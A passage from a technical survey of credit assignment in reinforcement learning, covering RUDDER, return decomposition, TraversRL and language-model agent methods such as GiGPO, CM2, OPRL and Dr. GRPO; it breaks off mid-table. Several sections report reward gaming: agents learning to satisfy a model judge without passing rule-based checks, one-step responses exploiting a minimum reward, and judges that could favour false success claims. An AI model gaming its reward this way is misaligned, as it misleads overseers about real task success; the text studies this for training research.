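The changes add up to the last prediction, which here equals the return. If the last prediction is wrong, the method also has to distribute the difference between it and the return. When each run's step rewards add up to its original score, the best policies stay the same, even if the score is poorly divided between steps.

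A good division speeds up learning. If the predictions are right on average, they already include everything the agent can expect to earn later, so the expected sum of future step rewards is zero after every step. The agent can then judge an action by its average immediate reward, without estimating what will follow.

Some of a step's reward comes from luck. Suppose the prediction was 0.5, a lucky event led to a state where the average is 0.7, and the agent's next action raised the prediction to 0.8. The reward is 0.3, but only 0.1 of it comes from the action. The luck doesn't bias the choice between actions, because its average depends only on the state and so works like a baseline.

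Unlike the regression above, the prediction doesn't require each action to have a fixed reward. If the score is minus the largest error, the prediction can fall when a new worst error occurs and stay level when a smaller error follows.

The network can fail to credit the right action if a later state already reveals the return. For example, if the final state includes a count of everything the agent has collected, the network can predict the return from that count without using the actions that raised it. The right predictions also depend on the current policy, so RUDDER has to keep updating them during training. Arjona-Medina and colleagues do not prove that this process reaches the best policy.

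In artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than a method that averages complete returns, and its advantage over several other standard methods grew exponentially with the delay. Adding RUDDER to PPO also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly in those with delayed rewards.

### Randomized return decomposition

Fitting step rewards to episode scores with a neural network has two problems when episodes are long. The network has to evaluate every step of an episode to learn from a single score. There are also far more steps than scores, so many sets of step rewards fit the data, and some of them are useless for training a policy.

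Ren and colleagues address both by sampling. From an episode of T steps, they pick k at random, add up the network's estimated rewards for those steps, and multiply by T/k to estimate the total. The training loss is

(score − (T/k) × sum of the k estimated rewards)²

averaged over episodes and random samples. The estimated total is correct on average, but it varies with the steps in the sample. This variation adds to the squared error, and it is larger when the step rewards in an episode differ more. Sampling therefore favours step rewards that are nearly equal, unless differences between episodes show otherwise.

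The two runs from the regression example show the effect. Each has four steps, and the true rewards are 1 for A and 2 for B. These are the values that minimize the loss:

| Steps sampled | Estimated reward for A | Estimated reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.375 | 1.625 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.750 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.875 |
| 4 (all) | 1.000 | 2.000 |

Sampling every step gives ordinary regression. Sampling one step is equivalent to splitting each run's score evenly among its steps and averaging the shares each action received. Smaller samples shrink the difference between the actions, but B is still the better choice in every row.

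On the MuJoCo tasks, the method performed substantially better than earlier ones, and Ren and colleagues found that the preference for equal rewards was crucial. This may be partly because a running robot covers distance throughout the episode, so dividing the score evenly is already a reasonable guess. It is a worse guess for the door task, where most of the credit belongs to two moments.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes another variation, which divides the return among time intervals instead of single steps. This could assign credit that neighbouring actions earn only in combination.

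### Dividing a metric exactly

If a program can compute the metric for an unfinished result, each step can be rewarded with the change it makes in the metric, as in the conversion by Nägele and colleagues. The designer then doesn't need to estimate step rewards.

Han, Wolfe and Howe (2026), in *TraversRL*, train a model on a task where this is possible, drawing a network of sidewalks and crossings from an aerial photograph. At each step, the model chooses a direction and distance for a new line, or stops and moves on to another point. The metric widens each line by a metre on either side and compares the area it covers with the true network:

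IoU = area covered by both networks / area covered by at least one

Suppose the true network covers 10 units of area, and the model draws three lines that don't overlap. The last two columns give the exact step rewards when the model draws the inaccurate line second and when it draws that line last.

| Line | New area | Part on the true network | Change in IoU, inaccurate line second | Change in IoU, inaccurate line last |
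|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate | 4 | 4 | +0.400 | +0.400 |
| Inaccurate | 4 | 1 | −0.015 | −0.062 |
| Short and accurate | 2 | 2 | +0.154 | +0.200 |

Both orders end with an IoU of 0.538. The same inaccurate line, in the same place, lowers the score four times as much when it comes at the end. An exact division of the score therefore shows how the score changed, but not what each line is worth independently of the others.

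How the agent uses these changes also matters. If each action's credit is its reward-to go, it equals the final score minus the score before the action. The earlier score is only a baseline, so the best policy stays the same. If each action gets credit only for its own change, the agent becomes short-sighted and would avoid a line that lowers the score slightly but leads to a whole street it hasn't drawn yet.

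### Step rewards in TraversRL

Han and colleagues instead reward each step with the share of the line's new area that lies on the true network. In the example, the three lines earn 1, 0.25 and 1. The changes in area and overlap add up to their totals, but these ratios do not add up to the IoU. The inaccurate line earns 0.25 even though it lowers the score.

To keep the step rewards from replacing the final score, training first gives every action the usual GRPO advantage, based on the IoU of four rollouts. It then subtracts the rollout's average step reward from each step reward, divides by the standard deviation, and adds a tenth of the result to that action's advantage. If the stop actions are left out, the three lines in the example get adjustments of +0.07, −0.14 and +0.07. In a good rollout, all three lines still get positive credit, but the inaccurate one gets less.

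Stopping earns a step reward of 0, the same as drawing a line entirely in the wrong place, so the adjustment discourages stopping even when it is correct. The effect seems to have been small, because the trained model drew sparser networks than the model that had learned only by imitation.

Han and colleagues also tried using step rewards alone, comparing each step with the same step number in the other rollouts, but training collapsed. Step rewards varied widely between rollouts because small shifts in a line changed its overlap and because the rollouts had different lengths and followed different routes. The seventh line may be on a different street in each rollout. AD-Memo's driving planner could compare rollouts step by step because a given step number always referred to the same moment of the same recorded drive.

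The table gives the IoU on test scenes from Washington State for three image networks.

| Image network | Imitation only | With the final-score reward | With the step adjustment added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.510 | 0.539 | 0.540 |
| ViT-S | 0.525 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Swin-T | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.584 |

The final score produced most of the improvement. The step adjustment clearly helped only Swin-T on these scenes, but it raised the IoU in five of six comparisons on separate test sets from Seattle and Washington, D.C.

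Training on IoU improved the networks' IoU more than their usefulness for finding a route. On the Washington State scenes, the final-score reward raised IoU by 5.1% on average but raised a measure of which parts of the map a pedestrian can walk between by only 0.6%. A gap of a few metres barely changes the covered area, but it can cut a route in two. The step adjustment raised the walking measure by a further 1.5%, though it doesn't reward connections directly either.

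## Language-model agents and how a final score is divided among their turns

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn it writes its reasoning and an action, such as a web search, a command or an edit to a file, and the environment returns a result. After the last turn, a test suite, a reference answer or a judge is used to give the whole run one score. A program usually can't score a half-finished software repair, although it can score some other partial work, such as a half-drawn map of sidewalks.

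According to Zhang's survey, runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop, take 5 to 20 turns. Runs on SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, take 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Choosing the wrong tool can ruin a run, while a badly formatted note rarely does any harm, yet GRPO gives both the same advantage.

### A useful search in a failed run

Suppose an agent has to find the year a bridge opened, and GRPO compares two runs.

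| Turn | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the bridge by name and finds its history | Searches for "bridge" and finds nothing useful |
| 2 | Opens the history page | Searches for the bridge by name and finds its history |
| 3 | Answers with the year construction began | Opens the history page |
| 4 | | Answers with the year the bridge opened |
| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage of every turn | −1 | +1 |

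The update discourages the good search that opened run A and encourages the useless one that opened run B.

These errors shrink as the agent collects more runs. Suppose a good first search leads to success 80% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time, because the agent can search again. If the agent starts with each equally often, the mean reward is 0.65. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the good search gets an average advantage of +0.15 and the useless one −0.15. With about 18 runs of each kind, the difference in success rates is twice its standard error. If the rates were 80% and 77%, this would take about 1,500 runs of each kind. Most turns in a long run probably have effects this small.

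### What an unbiased gradient leaves open

He et al. argue that a score for the whole response is enough because it gives the right gradient on average. Their proof assumes that the text so far and the next token fully determine the next state, which isn't true when a tool or a web page responds unpredictably. The conclusion still holds for agents, because the general policy-gradient derivation allows a random environment.

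The gradient can still be very noisy, so He and colleagues also derive a nearly optimal weight for each step, the number that multiplies its part of the gradient:

weight = expected score after the step − expected score before it

At every step, GRPO instead subtracts the group's mean score, which estimates the expected score at the start of the run. To see the difference, suppose a run has 100 turns, and each adds an independent random amount with mean 0 and variance 1 to the final score. The table gives the average squared weight on a turn, which determines how much noise the turn adds to the gradient.

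| Weight | Turn 1 | Turn 50 | Turn 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score − group mean | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Final score − expected score before the turn | 100 | 51 | 1 |
| Expected score after the turn − expected score before it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The group mean removes only the general level of the scores. Without a baseline, an average score of 50 would make every value in the first row 2,600. A baseline that depends on the state also removes luck from before the turn, but it cannot remove luck from after it. The method in the last row removes both, but only if the agent has accurate predictions of the score.

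Longer runs also make the gradient noisier, as in Jang's bound. If the terms from different turns are uncorrelated and the final score's variance stays the same, the gradient's variance grows only in proportion to the number of turns. Zhang's survey estimates that at 100 turns the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise, but cautions that no multiplier based on length alone holds everywhere. The survey cites RAGEN, a study in which agents trained on whole-run rewards came to repeat the same safe actions.

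He and colleagues propose an algorithm, TRePO, that estimates the expected scores by sampling several continuations from selected points in a response. They predict that it could beat GRPO with enough samples. Their argument therefore leaves room for finer credit, but a method that divides the score should reduce noise by enough to outweigh the bias it introduces.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

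GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, 2025) looks for states that several rollouts of a task have in common. It compares the rollouts as GRPO does, then compares the actions that agents took from each shared state:

advantage = GRPO advantage of the run + advantage among actions from the same state

In its simplest form, the second term is the return that followed the action minus the mean return from that state.

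Suppose an agent reaches the same page of search results in a shop in three runs. In the first, it clicks the right product and orders the right colour, earning 1. In the second, it clicks the right product but then orders the wrong colour, earning 0. In the third, it clicks the wrong product and earns 0. Subtracting the mean reward of 1/3 gives the two correct clicks +0.67 and −0.33, and the wrong click −0.33. What happened before the page no longer affects the comparison, but a later mistake still counts against a correct click.

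With discounting, this comparison can also reveal a wasted action in a successful run. Suppose an agent clicks the wrong product, goes back to the results page, clicks the right product and buys it for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, the return is 0.73 for the wrong click and 0.90 for the right one. Both clicks started from the same page, so the wrong one gets −0.09 and the right one gets +0.09.

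GiGPO needs no extra runs, labels or networks. Zhang's survey reports that it beat matched GRPO baselines on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the two methods again in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025). GiGPO led by 4 percentage points on WebShop, but its own results varied by about that much between training runs. It led by 0.3 points on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets.

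In an open conversation, the same state almost never occurs twice. An action with no others to compare it to gets a second term of zero, so GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

Treating states as the same when they only look the same can also give credit to the wrong action. Suppose some agents read the reviews before returning to the results page. They may be more likely to choose product X and to order the right size later. If the method matches runs by the page alone, choosing X gets credit for what the agents learned from the reviews.

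### Scoring each reply against a checklist

Many conversations have no result that a program can check. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that talk with a user and call tools, and uses a language model to judge them. The paper defines a turn as running from one user message to the agent's final reply. A turn can contain several steps, each of which is a tool call or the reply itself.

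GPT-5 first reads a recorded dialogue and writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each turn. In a dialogue about buying a van, for example, one item is whether the assistant suggests cheaper options once the payment exceeds the user's $500 target. Items can have prerequisites, and their weights add up to 1 in each turn. During training, a smaller model checks after each step which items the agent has satisfied. A turn's reward is the total weight of its satisfied items.

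CM2's developers compared three ways of assigning credit:

- At the trajectory level, GRPO compares the average turn reward of each rollout.
- At the turn level, it compares each turn's reward with the rewards for the same turn in the other rollouts.
- At the step level, it compares rollouts on each item and gives the result to the steps taken while that item was still open.

Suppose a rollout earns 1.0 in its first turn and 0.2 in its second, and the group averages for those turns are 0.6 and 0.5. Before division by the spread, turn-level credit gives +0.4 to the first turn and −0.3 to the second, while trajectory-level credit gives both turns +0.05.

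For a step-level example, suppose three of four rollouts satisfy an item. In those three, every step from when the item's prerequisites were met until the agent satisfied it gets +0.25. In the fourth, every step taken while the item was open gets −0.75. A wasted search before the useful one therefore still gets credit.

Models trained with step-level credit learned fastest at first, followed by those trained with turn-level credit. But training with either later collapsed, earlier and more severely with step-level credit, while models trained with trajectory-level credit kept improving. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors by the judge and the simulated tools. In their account, finer credit feeds these errors into the updates more often, and dividing by the spread can amplify them. The final version of CM2 therefore uses a detailed checklist but gives every step of a rollout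 the same advantage.

The checklists cost about $0.10 per dialogue, or about $800 for 8,000 dialogues. Computation costs more, because language models also have to judge every step and simulate more than 5,000 tools. Training used 64 GPUs for 680 hours. The table compares CM2 with further supervised training on the same dialogues, using three tool-use benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Supervised training | CM2 |
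|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| BFCL-V4, conversations | 26.8 | 36.5 |
| BFCL-V4, web search | 13.5 | 27.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.3 | 68.2 |

These results don't show how much a checklist improves on GRPO with a single pass-or-fail score, because the table has no such comparison.

Yes-or-no questions make a judge more consistent but don't remove its biases. A judge that errs on 5% of replies of every kind adds noise without changing which kind scores best. But if it passes 90% of the replies that solve a problem and 95% of those that falsely claim to, training favours the false claims, and collecting more rollouts makes it favour them more consistently.

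The judge doesn't have to be better at the task than the agent. CM2's 8-billion-parameter agent outscored the 30-billion-parameter judge in every row of the table except τ²-Bench.

### Estimating how a turn changes the chance of success

Another approach is to predict the chance of success after every turn and reward the change, much as RUDDER does with the predicted return. IGPO (Information Gain Policy Optimization, 2025), which Zhang's survey describes, uses logarithms:

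credit for turn t = log(chance of success after turn t) − log(chance before it)

Here is the credit for the two runs from the bridge example, with made-up predictions:

| Run | Action | Predicted chance | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (failed) | Good search | 0.40 → 0.80 | +0.69 |
| A (failed) | Opens the page | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0 |
| A (failed) | Wrong answer | 0.80 → 0.01 | −4.38 |
| B (succeeded) | Useless search | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0 |
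| B (succeeded) | Good search | 0.40 → 0.80 | +0.69 |
| B (succeeded) | Opens the page | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0 |
| B (succeeded) | Right answer | 0.80 → 0.99 | +0.21 |

The good search now gets the same credit in both runs, and the useless one gets none. The logarithm makes early progress on hard tasks count for more, since an increase from 0.01 to 0.02 gets the same reward as one from 0.40 to 0.80. SPA-RL, a similar method, rewards the plain difference, which would be 0.01 for the first increase and 0.40 for the second.

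Each turn's share of the final score depends on the predictions. SPA-RL trains a small network to make them, which adds almost no computation. IGPO can use a trained verifier or the language model itself. Another option is to continue the run several times from each turn and count the successes, as VinePPO does for mathematical reasoning.

Counting successes takes a lot of compute. For a run of 64 turns, the average in one SWE-bench experiment, eight continuations per turn require 512 partial runs. If the true chance of success is near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two estimates is about 25 points. Eight continuations are enough to detect a turn that decides the run, but not one that changes the chance of success by 5 points.

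The developer also has to restore the environment before every continuation, which can take minutes if the environment includes a container or a browser. AgentPRM avoids this by using a network's prediction for the next turn to train its prediction for the current one. It reports eight times the sample efficiency of labelling steps with sampled continuations.

### Learning step rewards from preferences between runs

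Liu and colleagues get step rewards without step labels or extra runs. Their method, OPRL (Online Process Reward Learning), trains a second language model alongside the agent. After each batch, it pairs successful runs with failed ones and trains this reward model to minimize

−log σ(β × [log-ratio of the successful run − log-ratio of the failed run])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A run's log-ratio is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to all the agent's actions, divided by the probability the agent gave them. Each action then earns its own part of that ratio:

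step reward = β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under the agent)

With β = 0.05, an action's reward is 0.020 if the reward model assigns it 1.5 times the probability the agent did, and −0.035 if it assigns half. OPRL subtracts the group's mean step reward from each step reward, divides by the spread of the group's step rewards, and adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole run.

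The reward model's loss raises the probability of every action in the successful run, including wasted ones, and lowers the probability of every action in the failed run, so a single pair of runs doesn't show which actions mattered. The model can separate good actions from wasted ones only by learning patterns across many pairs. The main extra computation is training this model and running it on every rollout. In these experiments it had 7 billion parameters, as did the agent.

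Liu and colleagues tested OPRL on WebShop and VisualSokoban by adding it to RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each run's score with the average score of the others in its group. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
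| OPRL with RLOO | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

The gains are 9.1 and 5.4 points over RLOO, which is the matched comparison, and 6.4 and 6.1 points over GRPO. All the figures are based on each method's best validation scores, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate during training.

In SOTOPIA, which simulates social conversations, GPT-4o grades on a scale from 0 to 10 how well the agent achieves its private goal. In hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, a Llama model scored 7.16 when trained with OPRL and 6.68 when trained with GRPO. The gain is 0.48 points, or about 7%, though the paper reports it as 48%.

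Another experiment helps test the argument for whole-response rewards. Adding step rewards to the final score gives the same gradient, on average, as crediting them step by step, as He and colleagues point out. When Liu and colleagues added the learned step rewards to the final score, success on WebShop rose from 76.6% to 81.3%. When they gave each step its own advantage, it rose to 89.1%. The learned rewards therefore seem to help both by adding information and by directing credit to particular steps. But each version had only one training run, and the two versions scale the step rewards differently, so the sizes of the two effects are uncertain.

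### Step rewards that predict success without causing it

Suppose an agent often writes "The fix is simple" after it has found a bug. The sentence predicts success but doesn't cause it. If a success predictor's estimate doesn't rise at the turn in which the agent found the bug, it may jump at this sentence instead. Training then teaches the agent to write the sentence in every run, which raises the step rewards but not the success rate.

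Whole-run rewards avoid this error on average. An agent samples its next action at random, with probabilities that depend only on what it has read and written so far, which makes each run a small randomized experiment. Among runs with the same history, those with the sentence succeed no more often than those without it, so its average advantage is zero. A step reward learned from past runs can still make this error.

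Zhang's survey describes a direct test. A developer restores the situation just before a turn, tries both the original action and an alternative, and lets the agent finish the task many times from each:

effect = average score after the original action − average score after the alternative

The survey proves that this estimate is unbiased if both branches start from the same state and use the same later policy, environment and scoring rule. For the sentence about the fix, the effect would be close to zero. The result depends on which alternative is used for comparison, so a search that looks useful compared with doing nothing can look useless compared with a better search.

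When success rates are near 50%, estimating the difference between two branches with a standard error of 5 points takes about 200 continuations of each. Doing this for every turn would take too much compute, but a developer could test a sample of turns and check whether the step rewards agree with the measured differences.

Restoring the state is also difficult, because feeding the earlier text back into the model may not reproduce its exact internal state and doesn't undo changes to a database or a website. The survey recommends running identical branches several times to measure how much they differ by chance.

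A successful run doesn't show whether a particular turn helped or the agent was lucky. Two methods from 2026, HCAPO and C3, avoid reruns by having a language model judge what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The survey treats their scores as the model's opinion until someone compares them with real reruns.

Text logs alone aren't always enough to determine which action is better. Suppose a hidden program sends each request to tool A or tool B, depending on the state of a server, and every recorded request succeeds. Tool A might always work while B works only in the server state where the program chooses it, or the reverse might be true. The logs are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can determine which tool is better.

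### How comparable the reported gains are

Zhang's survey examined the full text of 42 papers that propose credit-assignment methods for language models. They weren't a random sample, but the gaps in reporting are large:

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that scores the whole run | 40 |
| Test that isolates the credit-assignment method | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget for both sides | 19 |
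| Numerical cost of the extra credit assignment | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Most of the papers show that a method beat some baseline in their own setting, but fewer than half fully matched the conditions. The papers also use different models, tasks and budgets, so the survey dropped an earlier table of reported gains and doesn't rank the methods.

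OPRL's 9-point gain over RLOO on WebShop can't be compared with CM2's 8-point gain over supervised training on τ²-Bench, because the baselines and benchmarks differ. GRPO, GiGPO and OPRL were tested on the same two benchmarks, which makes their results more informative, although OPRL's developers ran the comparison.

Matching the computing budget matters because a developer can also reduce noise by sampling more runs. CM2's validation reward rose when its developers increased the runs per task from 24 to 48 while giving every step the same advantage. Zhang expects finer credit to become the better use of computation as runs get longer, but found no paper that systematically compared the two options.

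## Language-model agents and how the length of a run changes the reward

One agent may finish a task in 5 steps while another takes 50, and this difference can change the reward even when every step is equally good. Length can also affect the formula that turns the reward into an update, and removing its effect on either the reward or the update doesn't remove its effect on the other.

### Adding, averaging or taking the minimum

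Suppose a judge scores every step of a run, and the designer has to combine the scores into one reward.

| Run | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 steps at 0.5 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 steps, one at 0.1 and the rest at 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| 30 steps, one at 0.1 and the rest at 0.5 | 14.6 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

If a run's reward is the sum of its step rewards, a long run that contains a mistake earns far more than a short run without one. Positive step rewards help keep a simulated robot upright, but they also give an agent that already has the answer an incentive to keep searching.

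Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, use an average. SeekJudge is a 9-billion-parameter model that judges agents as they operate a computer through screenshots. It scores the whole run and also puts each step into one of nine classes. Completing a sub-goal earns 0.15, undoing an earlier mistake earns 0.05 and an ordinary step on the right path earns 0. A pointless repetition costs 0.05 and a harmful action costs 0.15. The reward is

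R = score of the whole run + 2 × mean step score

and GRPO gives every step of the run the same advantage. Wan and colleagues average the step scores so that a longer run earns nothing extra for taking more steps.

But averaging can shrink the penalty for a mistake. If all the other steps score 0, one harmful action lowers the reward by 0.06 in a 5-step run but by only 0.02 in a 15-step run. An agent that has made a mistake can therefore raise its average by adding harmless steps. Padding also dilutes the credit for a completed sub-goal, so it lowers the reward of a good run. The score of the whole run discourages padding because it can never rise when redundancy increases.

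On tasks in a presentation program, agents trained with the full reward succeeded in 38.8% of tests, compared with 33.6% for agents trained without the step scores. But agents trained with a judge that only passed or failed each run reached 35.9%, and results varied by about 2 points between repeated runs, so the benefit of the detailed scores is uncertain. Wan and colleagues didn't compare averaging with summing, so the experiment doesn't show how much averaging helped. When they also added each step's score to that step's own reward, average success fell by 3.4 points for one agent and hardly changed for another.

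Across two agents and three kinds of task, training with SeekJudge as the reward led to a test success rate 3.3 points higher than training with the benchmark's own rule-based checks. To some extent, the agents also learned to pass SeekJudge without passing the rule-based checks. For one agent, the share of training runs that passed SeekJudge rose by 13.7 points, while the share that passed the rule-based checks rose by 9.5. When the reward came from CUAJudge, an earlier model-based judge, the share that passed CUAJudge rose by 30.1 points, while the share that passed the rule-based checks rose by 5.1.

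### Why summed scores led to gaming

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a network to score each step of mathematical reasoning, then used the scores as rewards for a language model. When they credited each step with the sum of the scores from that step onward, training collapsed almost at once.

One of the training examples shows the cause. The model spent three steps thinking about a problem and six steps solving it incorrectly. The table leaves out the baseline.

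| Step | Score | Credit with a sum | Credit with a minimum | Credit with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
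| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

The sum reinforces thinking steps and discourages attempts at a solution, so a model trained this way learned to produce only thinking steps.

Their method, PURE, treats a response as only as good as its worst step. Every step up to the worst one gets the minimum score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of this rule. It replaces each score r with

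r × e^(−r/T) / (sum of e^(−r/T) over all steps)

and then adds up the new scores from each step onward. Low scores get the largest weights, and as T approaches zero only the worst score counts. The last column uses T = 1, and its largest penalty falls on step 5, the first incorrect step.

With PURE, training on step scores performed about as well as training on checked final answers, in about 30% as many training steps. The best model combined step scores with a 10% share of checked answers and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

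When the reward is the minimum of the step scores, it depends only on the worst step. A run with nine good steps and one bad one gets the same reward as a run with ten equally bad steps. An agent that makes a mistake and repairs it keeps the low score, even if it completes the task. Errors by the judge are also more likely to lower the reward of a long run. If each good step has an independent 5% chance of wrongly getting a low score, 40% of flawless 10-step runs get a low reward, compared with 79% of flawless 30-step runs.

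Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so this reward encourages an agent to take as few steps as possible. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that some responses gamed the reward by using only one step or none, and they changed the baseline to prevent the single-step kind. The answer checker also sometimes accepted long, highly repetitive responses as correct, which made training collapse within five updates.

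### Dividing the update by the length of the response

GRPO has a second length effect, which occurs even if the reward doesn't depend on length. Its formula averages over the tokens of each response, so an advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a response of 100 tokens and −0.001 per token in a response of 1,000.

Suppose two wrong answers are identical until one stops at token 100 and the other continues to token 1,000. If a penalty of 1 is averaged over each answer's tokens, the choice to stop gets −0.01 and the choice to continue gets −0.001. The update then discourages stopping ten times as strongly as continuing, so it favours long wrong answers. Without the averaging, the policy gradient would weight both choices equally, since both answers are wrong. For right answers the signs reverse, and the update favours short ones.

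Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, described this bias and proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and by the standard deviation, so every token's weight depends only on the reward minus the group's mean. They report that the change stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer and preserved reasoning performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve. *CWM* (2025), which trains a coding model over many turns, also leaves out the division by length.

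Other measurements suggest the effect is real but sometimes small. *R²PO* (2026) compared a GRPO model early in training with a later one on 100 school-level word problems. The average length of wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while that of right answers stayed at 212. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that a simpler training method also produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers than when it learned only from right ones.

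*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias matters little in GRPO because right and wrong answers contribute roughly equally to each update. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that limits changes at the level of whole responses instead of single tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones and reached the same conclusion with and without the bias.

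### Long failures in web agents

The bias should matter more when failures are much longer than successes, which is common among agents. In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that use websites through screenshots. At the start of training, failed runs averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1. In many of the failed runs, the agent reached the step limit without doing anything clearly wrong.

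The usual formula for such agents divides each run's update by its number of steps. Bai and colleagues divide by a constant, 10, instead. Here is the effect in a group of eight runs with three successes, if each run has the average length for its outcome:

| Run | Advantage | Weight per step, divided by the run's length | Weight per step, divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 5.1 steps | +1.29 | +0.253 | +0.129 |
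| Failure, 12.5 steps | −0.77 | −0.062 | −0.077 |

With the usual formula, a step in a successful run counts about four times as much as a step in a failed one. With the constant, it counts 1.7 times as much, which is the ratio of the advantages. AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design* explains that a run's total influence then grows in proportion to its length.

In training, the constant shortened both the runs and the agent's responses at each step, but left the success rate almost unchanged. These agents see only the previous screenshot and their own previous response, so they copy their notes into each new response and add to them. With the usual formula, runs got longer, the notes accumulated and each response grew by about a third. Only 7% of runs with that formula kept the same headings in their notes from start to finish, compared with 65% with the constant.

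Bai and colleagues tested this explanation. Telling the agent to compress its notes reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Doubling the step limits, which allows longer failures, made the notes grow even faster. The notes also grew, though more mildly, with an algorithm that learns only from successes and still divides by length. That result doesn't fit the explanation well, because among successes the division should favour short runs.

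The complete system succeeded on 45.4% of test tasks, compared with 42.9% for the best earlier open system. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 4.8% to 7.1%. Bai and colleagues credit the constant with much of the improvement on harder tasks, but success was nearly equal with and without it in their direct comparison. The gains more likely come from other changes, such as learning from failures as well as successes. All of these results come from single training runs.

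### Whether longer responses mean better reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples, wrote increasingly long responses as training went on, and its accuracy rose. Many researchers took the added length as a sign that it was learning to check and correct its own work. Liu and colleagues argue that the training formula may have caused part of the increase in length.

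Dividing by response length may also explain why other groups saw the same growth with algorithms other than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source versions of PPO and found that all of them include this division, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

They also questioned whether self-correction was new in R1-Zero. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, wrote phrases such as "Wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but responses that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate.

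The bias can't explain all growth in length, because it favours short responses when the answer is right. If right answers get longer on problems of the same difficulty, something else is lengthening them, possibly better reasoning. Average length can't separate the two explanations. A more useful test would record the lengths of right and wrong answers separately, then repeat the training without the division. In the web-agent experiment, removing the division shortened the runs at the same success rate, so the extra steps there were mostly waste. The same may not be true of mathematics, where a long calculation can be necessary.

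### What happens at the step limit

Every agent has a limit on steps or tokens, and the designer has to decide how to score a run that reaches it. Counting the run as a failure teaches the agent to finish in time. But it also discourages every step of a run that was one step from success, and it can teach the agent to guess near the limit, since a guess is sometimes right and an unfinished run always counts as a failure. Leaving unfinished runs out of the update avoids discouraging their good steps, but then the agent is never discouraged from running until the limit. Robot trackers can use a predicted return in place of the missing rewards, but GRPO has no network to make that prediction.

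The GRPO variant DAPO uses a graded penalty for long responses. The penalty is zero until a response nears the length limit, then grows linearly over a set number of tokens to −1 at the limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and a penalty zone of 200, a response of 800 tokens loses nothing, one of 900 loses 0.5 and one of 1,000 loses 1. The model can therefore learn to shorten its responses before they get cut off, but the penalty gives it no reason to shorten responses that are already under 800 tokens.

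A designer can also penalize every step. Chen, Zhou and Wu (2026) tried this in *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* with an image-search tool that language-model agents can call. The tool follows clues from one image to the next. It can make up to 16 decisions, and at each one it selects an image, goes back one image or stops. The reward is 1 for stopping at a correct image and 0 otherwise, including when the tool runs out of decisions.

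With this reward, training made the searches longer, and more of them ran out of decisions. Running out costs no more than a wrong answer, so a search that hasn't found the target loses nothing by continuing. Chen and colleagues then subtracted a small amount λ for each decision:

| Search | λ = 0 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.05 |
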